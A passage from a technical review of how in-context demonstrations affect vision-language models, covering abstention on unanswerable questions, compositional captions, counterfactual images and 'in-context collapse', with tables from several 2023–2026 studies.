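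They also made IDEFICS-9B decline questions it should have answered. Besides F1, Shukor and colleagues report how often the decision to answer or abstain was right, which was 73.9% zero-shot and 81.8% at 32 shots. A model that never abstains would get about 78%. Together with the 22% share of absurd questions, these figures imply roughly the following:

| IDEFICS-9B | Absurd questions declined | Sensible questions declined |
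|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22% | 11% |
| 32 shots | 86% | 19% |

The model therefore caught four times as many absurd questions, but it also refused about one sensible question in five. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal.

Newer models still fail to abstain. In one check, *OneScene-Bench* (2026) gives models questions about a picture without the picture. The open models Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout but only 21 of 700 about counting.

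Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Knowing What Not to Answer*, tested demonstrations on a harder version of the problem. Their benchmark, KoNA, has five kinds of request that a model should not simply carry out:

- The question contains a false detail, such as "three small cats" for a sign that shows two.
- The detail is real but hidden or blurred, such as the brand name on a distant kite.
- The question assumes something plausible that a photograph cannot confirm, for example that a dog in a Santa hat is posing on Christmas morning.
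- The request is for a physical task, such as changing a car's oil.
- The request is for help with something illegal, such as entering a parked train unnoticed.

Each request comes in a single version and a compound version, which adds a part that the model can and should answer. For the kite, the compound version also asks about its shape. A compound response counts as correct only if the model handles both parts properly, so refusing the whole request is marked wrong. GPT-5-mini judged the responses and agreed with human judges on 94.8% of decisions in a sample.

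The table gives average accuracy, with the single version first and the compound version second. "Instructed" means the prompt explained when to correct, express uncertainty or refuse.

| Model | Default prompt | Instructed | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 25% / 10% | 32% / 8% | 32% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29% / 11% | 47% / 16% | 31% / 15% |
| InternVL3-78B | 35% / 23% | 66% / 45% | 68% / 64% |
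| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59% / 34% | 87% / 79% | 76% / 68% |
| GPT-5 | 55% / 42% | 72% / 60% | 75% / 63% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 49% / 39% | 85% / 77% | 79% / 71% |

This supports the earlier finding for large models. On compound questions about hidden or blurred details, which Shukor and colleagues had not tested, five demonstrations raised GPT-5's score from 48% to 72% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 39% to 69%. The two small models gained very little. Demonstrations may not be necessary, though, since a written instruction worked better for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini and nearly as well for GPT-5. The exception was InternVL3-78B, which scored 19 points higher on compound questions with demonstrations than with an instruction.

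Demonstrations hardly helped with false details. On compound questions of that kind, GPT-5 rose from 14% to 21%, but Gemini fell from 38% to 32% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 40% to 37%. One might suspect that the models cannot see such small details. But Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the two small models on 1,300 KoNA examples, and InternVL3-2B went from 10% to 82% on the same questions. The details therefore seem to be visible even to a 2-billion-parameter model, and the demonstrations failed to make the larger models check them. (Fine-tuning may have helped partly because the training questions came from the same generators as the test questions.)

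After fine-tuning, the two small models averaged 90% and 87% on compound questions, above every prompted model in the table. But they were trained on 1,300 examples, while the prompted models were given five, so the result doesn't show that training makes better use of each example. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) finds that post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training) raises refusal rates much more than instructions do, but some of the resulting responses combine the language of refusal with an attempted answer.

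### Compositionality

To test compositionality, Shukor and colleagues gave the model one caption and asked whether it described the image. The false captions came from CREPE. Some differ from a true caption by a single object, attribute or relation, while others join two phrases that each contain such a change. The demonstrations included both true and false captions.

Demonstrations made almost no difference on single changes, where chance is 50%. OpenFlamingo v2 ended at 52.2%, slightly below where it began, and IDEFICS-9B gained 2.5 points. The models did very well when the false caption came from a random other photograph, so they had no trouble with the task itself.

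On compound changes, demonstrations raised IDEFICS-9B's score from 62.6% to 86.4% and OpenFlamingo v2's from 60.8% to 75.6%. But the demonstrations may only have taught the models to reject long or odd captions, a shortcut that CREPE allows. The single-change results support this explanation, since a model that had learned to compare captions with images should have improved on single changes too. All the models also did poorly on SugarCrepe, a benchmark with more natural false captions written by a language model.

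*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) warns that SugarCrepe cannot adequately test a model's sensitivity to wording or its understanding of meaning. Its successor, SugarCrepe++, provides two correct captions in different words and requires the model to rank both above a false one. Models trained on false captions made to resemble the correct ones lose a lot of accuracy on SugarCrepe++. A gain from demonstrations would count as compositional ability only if it also appeared on this kind of test.

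Evidence since 2023 gives little reason to revise the negative finding. The closest recent evidence comes from KoNA's false details, where a caption-like description has one detail wrong. Demonstrations did little there too.

### Explanations and instruction following

Shukor and colleagues gave each model an image, a question and the correct answer, and asked it to explain the answer. Each demonstration also included an explanation written by a person. Demonstrations raised CIDEr scores by a large margin, 22.8 points for IDEFICS-9B and 24.3 for OpenFlamingo v2, and the first four gave IDEFICS-9B more than half of its gain. Larger models generally did better. With demonstrations, IDEFICS-80B overtook the best model fine-tuned for the task.

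Some of the gain may come from copying the demonstrations' phrasing, since the demonstrations and the reference explanations come from the same dataset, VQA-X. The gain is therefore better evidence that the explanations became more like human ones than that they became more accurate.

Instruction following improved a little. The test instructions, taken from the LLaVA dataset, asked for detailed descriptions, answers to complex questions, or conversation. GPT-4's scores for the answers rose with the number of demonstrations, mostly for models without instruction tuning. The answers became longer and fuller, but some also contained invented objects or contradicted the picture. Answers already scored fairly high when the prompt had only two examples without images, so much of the improvement may be a change of style that depends little on the demonstration images.

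### Three ways to build a better prompt

Shukor and colleagues then tested three other ways of arranging demonstrations on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Several differences printed in their tables do not match the scores next to them. For example, one loss is printed as 6.29, but the scores are 80.51 and 73.22, which differ by 7.29. The differences below are calculated from the scores.

Chain-of-Hindsight ICL puts a good and a bad answer in every demonstration. It adapts a training method in which a language model learns from both and then receives a request for the good kind. For explanations, the good answer $R_i^+$ was the human one and the bad answer $R_i^-$ was one that the model had written earlier, itself prompted with 32 demonstrations. With $T^+$ and $T^-$ for the labels that announce each kind, and $Q$ for the question together with its correct answer, the prompt is

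$$D=\{(I_i,\,Q_i,\,T^+,R_i^+,\,T^-,R_i^-)\}_{i=1}^{k},\qquad \text{followed by } (I_q,\,Q_q,\,T^+)$$

The prompt ends with the good label, so the model should continue with a good explanation. OpenFlamingo v2 gained 9.3 CIDEr points at 4 shots, 4.3 at 8 and 1.9 at 16, but lost 7.3 at 32. IDEFICS-9B gained between 0.4 and 3.4 points. Its gain of 2.0 at 32 shots is smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary 32-shot score (2.95). Some of the explanations only described the image, and others mentioned things that weren't in it.

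The method seems useful mainly when good examples are scarce. Even then, it needs bad answers, and producing them took 32 demonstrations in this experiment.

Self-Correcting ICL splits abstention into two steps. The model first answers the question as usual. It then receives the same question with a fixed second question $Q'$, which asks whether the image makes it possible to answer. The demonstrations for this second step show a "yes" or "no" label $r_i$ for each question:

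$$o_1=\text{VLM}\big(\{(I_i,Q_i,A_i)\},\,I_q,Q_q\big),\qquad o_2=\text{VLM}\big(\{(I_i,Q',Q_i,r_i)\},\,I_q,Q',Q_q\big)$$

$$\text{final answer}=\begin{cases}\text{doesnotapply} & \text{if } o_2=\text{no}\\ o_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With 32 demonstrations in the second step, this raised abstention F1 by a lot when the first step had few demonstrations and by little when it had many:

| Shots in the first step | IDEFICS-9B, ordinary | IDEFICS-9B, self-correcting | OpenFlamingo v2 9B, ordinary | OpenFlamingo v2 9B, self-correcting |
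|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.0 | 49.6 | 28.3 | 47.3 |
| 8 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 42.0 | 52.9 |
| 16 | 60.2 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 32 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 59.9 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because it compares 4 demonstrations with 36. A user with 32 labelled examples would get better results by putting them all in one ordinary prompt, which gives IDEFICS-9B an F1 of 67.5 instead of 49.6.

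When both steps used four demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B still gained 11.2 points, but the share of its decisions to answer or abstain that were correct fell from 74.7% to 68.5%. By the same calculation as before, it now declined about 28% of the sensible questions, up from 12%. This is hard to avoid because the second step can cancel an answer but cannot restore one that the model wrongly withheld. The method also works poorly with some models. Instruction-tuned IDEFICS-9B tended to answer the original question again instead of judging it.

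The idea behind the second step has held up well. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models, without demonstrations, on natural photographs with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. When the models were only asked to answer, the eight open ones abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the three closed ones on 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the question could be answered, the open models rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed ones 94.9%. The drawback, as in the older experiment, was that models also rejected answerable questions, 22.8% of them for the open models and 31.6% for the closed ones.

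He and Chen also found a direction in the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that separates answerable from unanswerable questions when the model has to judge them, and nearly as well when it only has to answer. Their explanation is that training rewards answers, so the model has information about whether a question is answerable but does not use it. This would explain why demonstrations work well for abstention, since a few solved cases can prompt a model to use an ability it already has. For single-word caption changes, the model may have little ability for demonstrations to draw on.

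Multitask ICL asks for two related things at once, in the hope that the second improves the first:

$$D=\{(I_i,\,Q_i^1,A_i^1,\,Q_i^2,A_i^2)\}_{i=1}^{k},\qquad \text{followed by } (I_q,\,Q_q^1)$$

For explanations, the model answered the question and then explained its answer. For abstention, it answered and then classified the question as relevant or irrelevant. For hallucination and compositionality, it also listed the objects in the image.

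The results are erratic. Listing objects reduced IDEFICS-9B's share of captions with an invented object from 9.6% to 7.7% at 32 shots without lowering CIDEr, one of the few cases where anything in the prompt reduced hallucination, but it raised OpenFlamingo v2's share from 9.0% to 10.7%. On abstention, IDEFICS-9B gained 5.8 F1 points at 4 shots but only 0.1 at 32, where its overall accuracy fell by 3.4 points. On explanations at 32 shots, it lost 4.3 CIDEr points, while its instruction-tuned version gained 10.4. Listing objects also raised OpenFlamingo v2's accuracy on compound caption changes from 75.6% to 84.9% at 32 shots, but its accuracy on single changes stayed at 53%.

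The two outputs sometimes contradicted each other. A model would reply "doesnotapply" but then label the question relevant, so it evidently had not used one task to check the other.

### How the instruction-tuned version compares

Shukor and colleagues made one partial comparison with training, giving the same kinds of demonstrations to IDEFICS-9B and its instruction-tuned version.

| Measure | Untuned, 4 shots | Tuned, 4 shots | Untuned, 32 shots | Tuned, 32 shots |
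|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object, % | 9.4 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Caption CIDEr | 100.5 | 133.9 | 103.2 | 136.6 |
| Abstention F1 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 67.5 | 72.8 |
| Single-word caption changes, % correct | 59.0 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 56.9 |
| Compound caption changes, % correct | 64.3 | 55.6 | 86.4 | 66.3 |
| Explanation CIDEr | 80.1 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 94.3 |

Tuning more than halved the number of captions with hallucinated objects, while the number of demonstrations hardly mattered. For abstention, however, the tuned model was no better than the untuned one with four demonstrations, and both improved enormously with 32.

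At 32 shots, the tuned and untuned models differ less in their abstention scores than in their behaviour. The tuned model decided correctly whether to abstain 88.4% of the time, which implies that it declined about 71% of the absurd questions and 7% of the sensible ones. The untuned model declined about 86% and 19%, respectively. Instruction tuning therefore mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, but it also led the model to answer more of the absurd questions.

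On explanations, the tuned model with 4 demonstrations matched the untuned model with 32. It did worse than the untuned model on caption changes. It scored 20 points lower on compound changes, possibly only because it relied less on the length and oddness of the false captions.

The comparison isn't a controlled test of training against demonstrations, because the tuned model had seen several additional datasets and the untuned model got nothing comparable in its prompt. The tuned model's developers had also trained all 9 billion of its parameters, including the language model, whereas the untuned version has 2 billion trained parameters and a frozen language model. The tuned model's extra data may have included captions like those in COCO, which could explain some of its captioning advantage. Its CIDEr score of 136.6 almost equals the 136.7 of BLIP-large, a captioning model fine-tuned on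 COCO itself.

In OpenFlamingo, instruction tuning on text alone had no consistent effect on zero-shot hallucination. Two of its versions use a language model that was tuned this way and then kept frozen. Invented objects appeared in 9.1% of the 3-billion-parameter version's zero-shot captions, against 6.9% for its untuned counterpart. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figure was 7.3%, against 8.4% without tuning. The mixed result suggests that IDEFICS improved because of the image data, the unfrozen language model, or both.

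None of the ten models had preference training, so the study cannot show how demonstrations compare with RLHF. Shukor and colleagues thought RLHF or more elaborate prompts might be needed to fix the flaws that remained.

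## When demonstrations correct an error and when they cause one

If demonstrations mainly help a model use abilities it already has, they should work well against training priors. A model that answers "2" for the three-legged peacock may be able to count to three. Wang and colleagues at Princeton University tested this in October 2026 and found that demonstrations corrected many such errors in large models. But two months earlier, Rostami (2026) had reported in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* that correctly labelled demonstrations made several models misclassify pictures that they classified correctly without demonstrations.

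### Counterfactual and ordinary images

The Princeton benchmark has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The main test uses 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones, such as a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Google's Gemini models generated or redrew both kinds, so a VLM could not tell them apart by signs of editing. Two people answered each question without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept an image only if both gave that answer. They rejected 426 of the 936 counterfactual candidates, including almost two thirds of those for leg-counting.

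Each prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations of the same task. As far as possible, every answer appeared equally often, and so did ordinary and counterfactual images. Except in the counting task, the question listed the possible answers, so a model did not need demonstrations to learn them. Wang and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of demonstrations.

With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual images and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the models learned more than the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of image. Ordinary images leave less room for improvement, but the 32B model started at 86.9% on them and could still have gained 13 points.

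The table shows the change for each task and model size, in percentage points, with counterfactual images first and ordinary images second.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 / −5.7 | +8.6 / 0.0 | +32.6 / −7.0 | +29.4 / −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +0.3 / +6.2 | +6.7 / +3.3 | +15.3 / −3.8 | +18.9 / +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +2.3 / +8.8 | +4.8 / +7.5 | +12.3 / 0.0 | +15.6 / +0.2 |
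| Direction | +8.5 / +6.6 | −11.5 / +0.5 | +21.0 / −0.5 | +39.8 / +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +1.2 / −0.9 | −3.4 / +7.8 | +5.2 / −0.2 | +12.3 / +2.9 |

In every task, the two larger models improved more on counterfactual images than on ordinary ones. The smaller models often improved at least as much on ordinary images, which looks more like learning the format. A control with shuffled labels supports this. On simple drawings, 32 mislabelled demonstrations lowered the 235B model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% but barely changed the 2B model's (63.7% to 63.4%), so the 2B model was hardly using the pairing of images and answers.

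The published numbers are not fully consistent. The 32B model's gain of 15.1 points on counterfactual images and loss of 1.6 on ordinary ones, weighted by the number of images, average to a gain of 5.7, but the reported overall gain is 9.7. For leg-counting, the gain of 32.6 and loss of 7.0 have a weighted average of 14.8, but the reported figure is 20.7. Under any of these numbers, counterfactual images improve more than ordinary ones. The loss on ordinary leg-counting is less certain, because an overall gain of 20.7 would require ordinary images to have improved.

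In the direction task, all of the counterfactual images show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary images do. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving those two answers more often after seeing them in the demonstrations.

Sixteen demonstrations also raised the overall accuracy of four other models with about 30 billion parameters, by 11.5 to 30.3 points. Leg-counting accuracy improved less consistently, rising from 42.0% to 76.4% for Gemma-4-31B but only from 30.0% to 30.6% for InternVL3.5-38B and from 30.0% to 31.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Even with demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-32B miscounted the legs of almost two thirds of the counterfactual animals, although its accuracy on them rose from 4.2% to 35.8%.

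To find out what the demonstrations contributed, Wang and colleagues varied them but always used 16. The scores are for Qwen3-VL-32B counting legs.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting drawn shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Counting animals' legs, but with blank images | 28.4% |

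Demonstrations with drawn shapes produced about half of the full gain. The shapes have no usual number of anything, so they cannot teach the model to distrust what it knows about animals. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model that the task is to count what is in the picture.

The demonstrations also raised accuracy when the question included a sentence that favored the wrong answer, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs." Without demonstrations, adding such a sentence lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 demonstrations, the model scored 51.0% with the sentence and 53.7% without it.

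Vo and colleagues found that demonstrations helped little in their study of biased answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the study using too few demonstrations, with too little variety in their answers.

### A formula for the effect

A model might reach its answer in different ways, for example by recalling how many legs peacocks have or by counting the legs in the picture. Wang and colleagues write the probability of an answer $A$ as a weighted sum over these ways, $s$:

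$$p(A\mid D,I_q,Q_q)=\sum_{s}\,p(A\mid I_q,Q_q,s)\;p(s\mid D,I_q,Q_q)$$

The first factor is the probability of that answer when the model uses way $s$. The second is the probability that it uses $s$, and only this factor depends on the demonstrations $D$. The formula therefore assumes that demonstrations affect how often the model counts but not how accurately.

Take some invented numbers for the three-legged peacock. Recalling the usual number gives the right answer with probability 0.05, and counting gives it with probability 0.9. Without demonstrations, the model relies on recall with probability 0.7, so its accuracy is

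$$0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.9=0.305$$

If demonstrations lower the weight on recall to 0.2, accuracy becomes

$$0.2\times0.05+0.8\times0.9=0.73$$

Now suppose the model counts badly, so its accuracy is only 0.4 when it counts. The same shift in weight then raises overall accuracy from 0.155 to 0.33. In general, the gain is the change in weight times the difference in accuracy between the two ways of answering. This is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the model that counts well and 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 for the one that counts badly.

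The same calculation shows how demonstrations can do harm. For an ordinary peacock, recall is right with probability, say, 0.98. Shifting the weight towards counting then lowers the good counter's accuracy slightly, from 0.956 to 0.916, but the bad counter's falls from 0.806 to 0.516. This could explain why, in the published figures, accuracy on ordinary images fell most in the counting task, which was also the hardest of the five.

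The formula describes the results but cannot predict them, because nobody can observe the weights directly. A large enough change in weight would explain almost any gain. More informative evidence comes from testing the formula's two assumptions, that demonstrations redirect the model to the relevant part of the picture and that they do not improve the underlying skill.

### Attention, masking and high counts

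The researchers tested the first assumption with tools that translate each visual token's internal vector into the closest words. In the peacock picture, some tokens translate to "peacock", which suggests the prior answer, and others to "leg", which marks the evidence for the right answer. The researchers then measured how much attention the model gave each group of tokens when answering.

With 16 demonstrations, attention moved from the first group to the second in all four models examined. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the average token of the "peacock" kind lost 0.0029 of the attention on the image, while the average one of the "leg" kind gained 0.0012. These changes are sizeable, since each of the image's 256 tokens would receive only 0.0039 if attention were spread evenly. However, the shift alone evidently does not guarantee a better answer, because tokens of the "peacock" kind lost even more attention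 (0.0034) in the 4B model, which improved much less on counterfactual images.

Masking gives stronger evidence because it changes what the model can use. The researchers gave the model no demonstrations and blocked the answer from using tokens of the "peacock" kind. As a control, they blocked the same number of other tokens, chosen at random.

| Accuracy on the main test | No change | Random tokens blocked | Prior tokens blocked | 16 demonstrations |
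|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, counting | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, sign shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, counting | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B, sign shape | 92.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 99.1% |

Blocking what identifies the animal or sign corrected many errors without any demonstrations, which supports the claim that the models already had the visual evidence. For counting, blocking produced only half to two thirds of the gain that demonstrations did, so demonstrations must do something else too. Blocking also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, where Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy fell from 68.2% to 63.5%.

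The second assumption, that demonstrations do not improve the skill itself, fits the results for higher counts. Demonstrations helped less with counterfactual animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. Wang and colleagues also made 450 drawings, each showing 8 to 16 simple shapes, for which no prior suggests an answer. Demonstrations had an erratic effect on these, and for some counts, including 10 and 15, the model did worse with demonstrations than without.

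### Correct demonstrations that cause errors

Rostami tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters on much simpler tasks. The models sorted pictures into four classes, so guessing would get 25% right. The pictures were small photographs from the CIFAR dataset, photographs of clothing, and computer-drawn shapes. In the main condition, every demonstration had its correct everyday label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat.

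Without demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of the CIFAR photographs correctly. With one demonstration, it classified 43% correctly. Accuracy rose to 61% with two demonstrations, but fell to 44% with 16 and 38% with 64. All of the model's answers were valid class names, so formatting did not cause the errors.

Rostami calls this "in-context collapse". The formal definition covers any fall in accuracy as demonstrations accumulate, but in practice he looks for a fall below the zero-shot score that exceeds the variation between runs. By his count, eight of the 11 models collapsed to some degree on the photographs. The table shows six models with no demonstrations and with either 16 for Qwen2-VL or eight for the others. The last column shows an arbitrary-label test on the same photographs.

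| Model | Correct everyday labels | Made-up labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92% → 64% | 28% → 32% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 84% → 24% | 28% → 16% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

A model can keep its accuracy when demonstrations are added without being able to learn from them. SmolVLM-2B's accuracy stayed fairly stable with everyday labels, but the model could not learn made-up ones, which suggests that it made little use of the demonstrations. Only the two 7B Qwen models learned the made-up labels, and one of them lost 17 points of accuracy with the everyday labels.

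Some of the weakest models collapse partly because they fail to produce usable answers. With eight demonstrations, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 72% to 4%, and more than 90% of its outputs were not valid labels. Rostami bases his explanation on Qwen2-VL-2B because it did not have this problem.

His main clue is the copy rate, the share of answers that match the label of the last demonstration. With $\hat y_q$ for the model's answer and $y_K$ for the last of $K$ labels,

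$$r(K)=\Pr\,[\,\hat y_q=y_K\,]$$

Even a perfect model would have a copy rate of 25% here, since the last demonstration belongs to the right class a quarter of the time. With one demonstration, Qwen2-VL-2B's copy rate was 83%.

Copying can be treated as another way of answering in the Princeton formula. Suppose that the model copies with probability $c$ and otherwise answers as it would without demonstrations. Its copy rate is then $c+0.25(1-c)$, and setting this to 0.83 gives $c\approx0.77$. Copying is right 25% of the time and the usual way 94% of the time, so the expected accuracy is

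$$0.77\times0.25+0.23\times0.94\approx0.41$$

The measured accuracy was 43%, so copying the last label can explain nearly all of the loss from the first demonstration. It cannot explain the later losses, because the copy rate fell to between 35% and 42% with more demonstrations. By the same calculation, accuracy should then have been about 80%, but it was only about 40 to 60%. These results do not support Rostami's claim that copying the last label accounts for almost all of the lost accuracy. The model may also have been copying earlier labels, which the copy rate does not measure.

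The effect was smaller outside classification. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 70% to 62% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, while the 7B version rose from 72% to 74%. Both models improved on multiple-choice science questions, probably because the demonstrations taught them the answer format.

Rostami also tested four closed models on the CIFAR photographs. Three stayed accurate, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations and then partly recovered. This is weak evidence of a general problem in large models, because it comes from a single run on 24 to 40 pictures, where 12% is about three to five correct answers. The same model made no mistakes on the drawn shapes and learned made-up labels for the photographs. Wordy answers may also have lowered its score, since Rostami had to switch to a stricter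 one-word prompt for the made-up labels.

### Repairing the collapse with an adapter

To find out where in the model the problem lies, Rostami trained small LoRA adapters in different parts of Qwen2-VL-2B, each for 150 steps on prompts with eight demonstrations whose labels were made up. If an adapter in one part restored the ability to learn such labels and an adapter of similar size elsewhere did not, the location should matter. The table shows accuracy on made-up labels with 16 demonstrations, after training separately on each kind of picture.

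| Place of the adapter | Drawn shapes | CIFAR photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 39% | 34% |
| Connector | 91% | 69% |
| First third of the language model | 96% | 64% |
| Middle third | 63% | 59% |
| Last third | 8% | 23% |

Rostami concludes that the model fails to combine the demonstrations' images and labels in its early and middle layers, and that the last layers only put a decision already made into words. The connector and early-layer adapters worked well on both kinds of pictures. On the drawn shapes, they also brought accuracy with the everyday labels back to about 99%.

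The result for the last layers is harder to interpret because the paper describes the training in two incompatible ways, and it is unclear which one produced the results. In the equations, the adapter is rewarded for giving the new picture's made-up label, but in the account of the experiment, it is rewarded for giving the true class name. An adapter that had learned to answer "circle" would score zero on a test that expects a made-up word, so the last-layer adapter's 8% might mean that it had learned the wrong task very well. But it is hard to see how the early-layer adapter could have reached 96% if training had rewarded the true names.

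The repair carries over to new pictures, which is the more useful finding. Rostami trained one adapter, spanning the connector and the early and middle layers, on drawn shapes only, then tested it on photographs without further training. The scores are again for made-up labels with 16 demonstrations.

| Model | CIFAR photographs | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 34% → 71% | 18% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38% → 68% | 29% → 40% |
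| InternVL3-2B | 22% → 36% | 28% → 43% |

(A second table in the paper gives 78% instead of 71% for what appears to be the same test.) The improvement fits what Shabtay and colleagues found with their synthetic puzzles. In Qwen2-VL-2B, an adapter without the connector part transferred just as well, so that part does not seem essential.

These transfer tests measure only whether the model can learn new labels. Rostami treats that as separate from whether it stays accurate on everyday labels, and he does not report whether the shapes-trained adapter restores the accuracy lost on photographs of cats and aeroplanes. Leaving out the demonstrations is an easier way to avoid that loss, since Qwen2-VL-2B gets 94% right without them.

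One proposal for users who cannot change the weights is to monitor the copy rate and keep adding demonstrations until it reaches a chosen limit. This does not help much if the first demonstration causes most of the damage. On the arbitrary-label test, the method scored 21%, slightly below chance.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is whether the model's usual answer was wrong. A model that relies on its prior will get a picture of a three-legged peacock wrong, so a change of approach can help. On ordinary photographs, such as one of a cat, Qwen2-VL-2B was already right 94% of the time and could hardly improve. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the large Qwen3-VL models lost little or no accuracy on ordinary images. Rostami suggests that the collapse occurs when demonstrations conflict with a strong prior, but labelling a cat "cat" does not conflict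 with the model's prior. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy also fell from 100% to 44% on drawn shapes labelled with their true names.

The size of the model explains more. Wang and colleagues also tested some small models, and their results look a lot like Rostami's. These are the scores for naming the shape of a drawn object, the easiest version of that task:

| Model | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | Standard deviation over sets of demonstrations |
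|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.3% | 54.5% | 39.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100.0% | 49.8% | 47.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy collapsed in both studies. The large standard deviations mean that accuracy depended heavily on which demonstrations the model received. It did very well with some sets and failed almost completely with others. Someone who tried only one set could easily conclude that demonstrations were either harmless or disastrous.

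Size alone does not determine which models collapse. In Rostami's tests, two other models with about 4 billion parameters were unaffected, while Llama-3.2-11B collapsed. Rostami argues that the difference lies in instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That is plausible, since dos Santos and colleagues found that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on demonstrations. But his clearest comparison suggests that size matters, because Qwen2-VL-2B collapses and Qwen2-VL-7B does not, even though he describes them as having the same training recipe and differing only in size. Testing his explanation would require models of the same size with different instruction tuning.

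Low image resolution probably made Rostami's tasks harder. His images were 112×112 pixels, which become only 16 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, while the Princeton images were 512×512 pixels, which become 256 tokens in Qwen3-VL. The effect shows on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. His two models scored 15% and 20% there without demonstrations, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.5% in another study. Blurred demonstrations may well be harder to learn from. But a collapse doesn't require low resolution, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B also collapsed on the Princeton images.

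Both studies balanced the labels when they used several demonstrations, so label balance does not distinguish them either. A single demonstration can show only one of the four labels, which may be why copying was most common with one demonstration. The fall from 94% to 43% in that case is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a balanced set. The scores with more demonstrations, such as 44% with 16, are better evidence of a lasting problem.

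Together, the studies support using demonstrations to counter training priors in large recent models, but not in small ones without testing first. The test has to include both ordinary and unusual images, and use several sets of demonstrations.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Earlier work had suggested that adding more demonstrations would keep helping. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to about 2,000 demonstrations on 14 datasets. Many of the pictures were medical scans or satellite images, for which the models had little useful prior knowledge. On ten classification datasets, the best number of demonstrations improved each model by an average of about 17 points. Some examples:

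| Task | GPT-4o, none → best | Gemini 1.5 Pro, none → best |
|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 34.9% → 53.6% | 33.3% → 56.5% |
| Eye diseases | 31.7% → 37.5% | 25.8% → 55.0% |
| Land cover in satellite images | 55.4% → 84.2% | 36.2% → 74.2% |
| Breeds of pet | 83.1% → 94.1% | 85.3% → 97.4% |
| Whether a drug binds, from a picture of the molecule | 50.0% → 55.0% | 48.0% → 55.5% |

The gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best number of demonstrations after seeing the test results. Gemini's accuracy on most datasets rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On many datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy instead dropped sharply with the first demonstrations and then rose above its zero-shot score. Rostami's models showed a similar early drop, but Qwen2-VL-2B had not recovered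 by 64 demonstrations.

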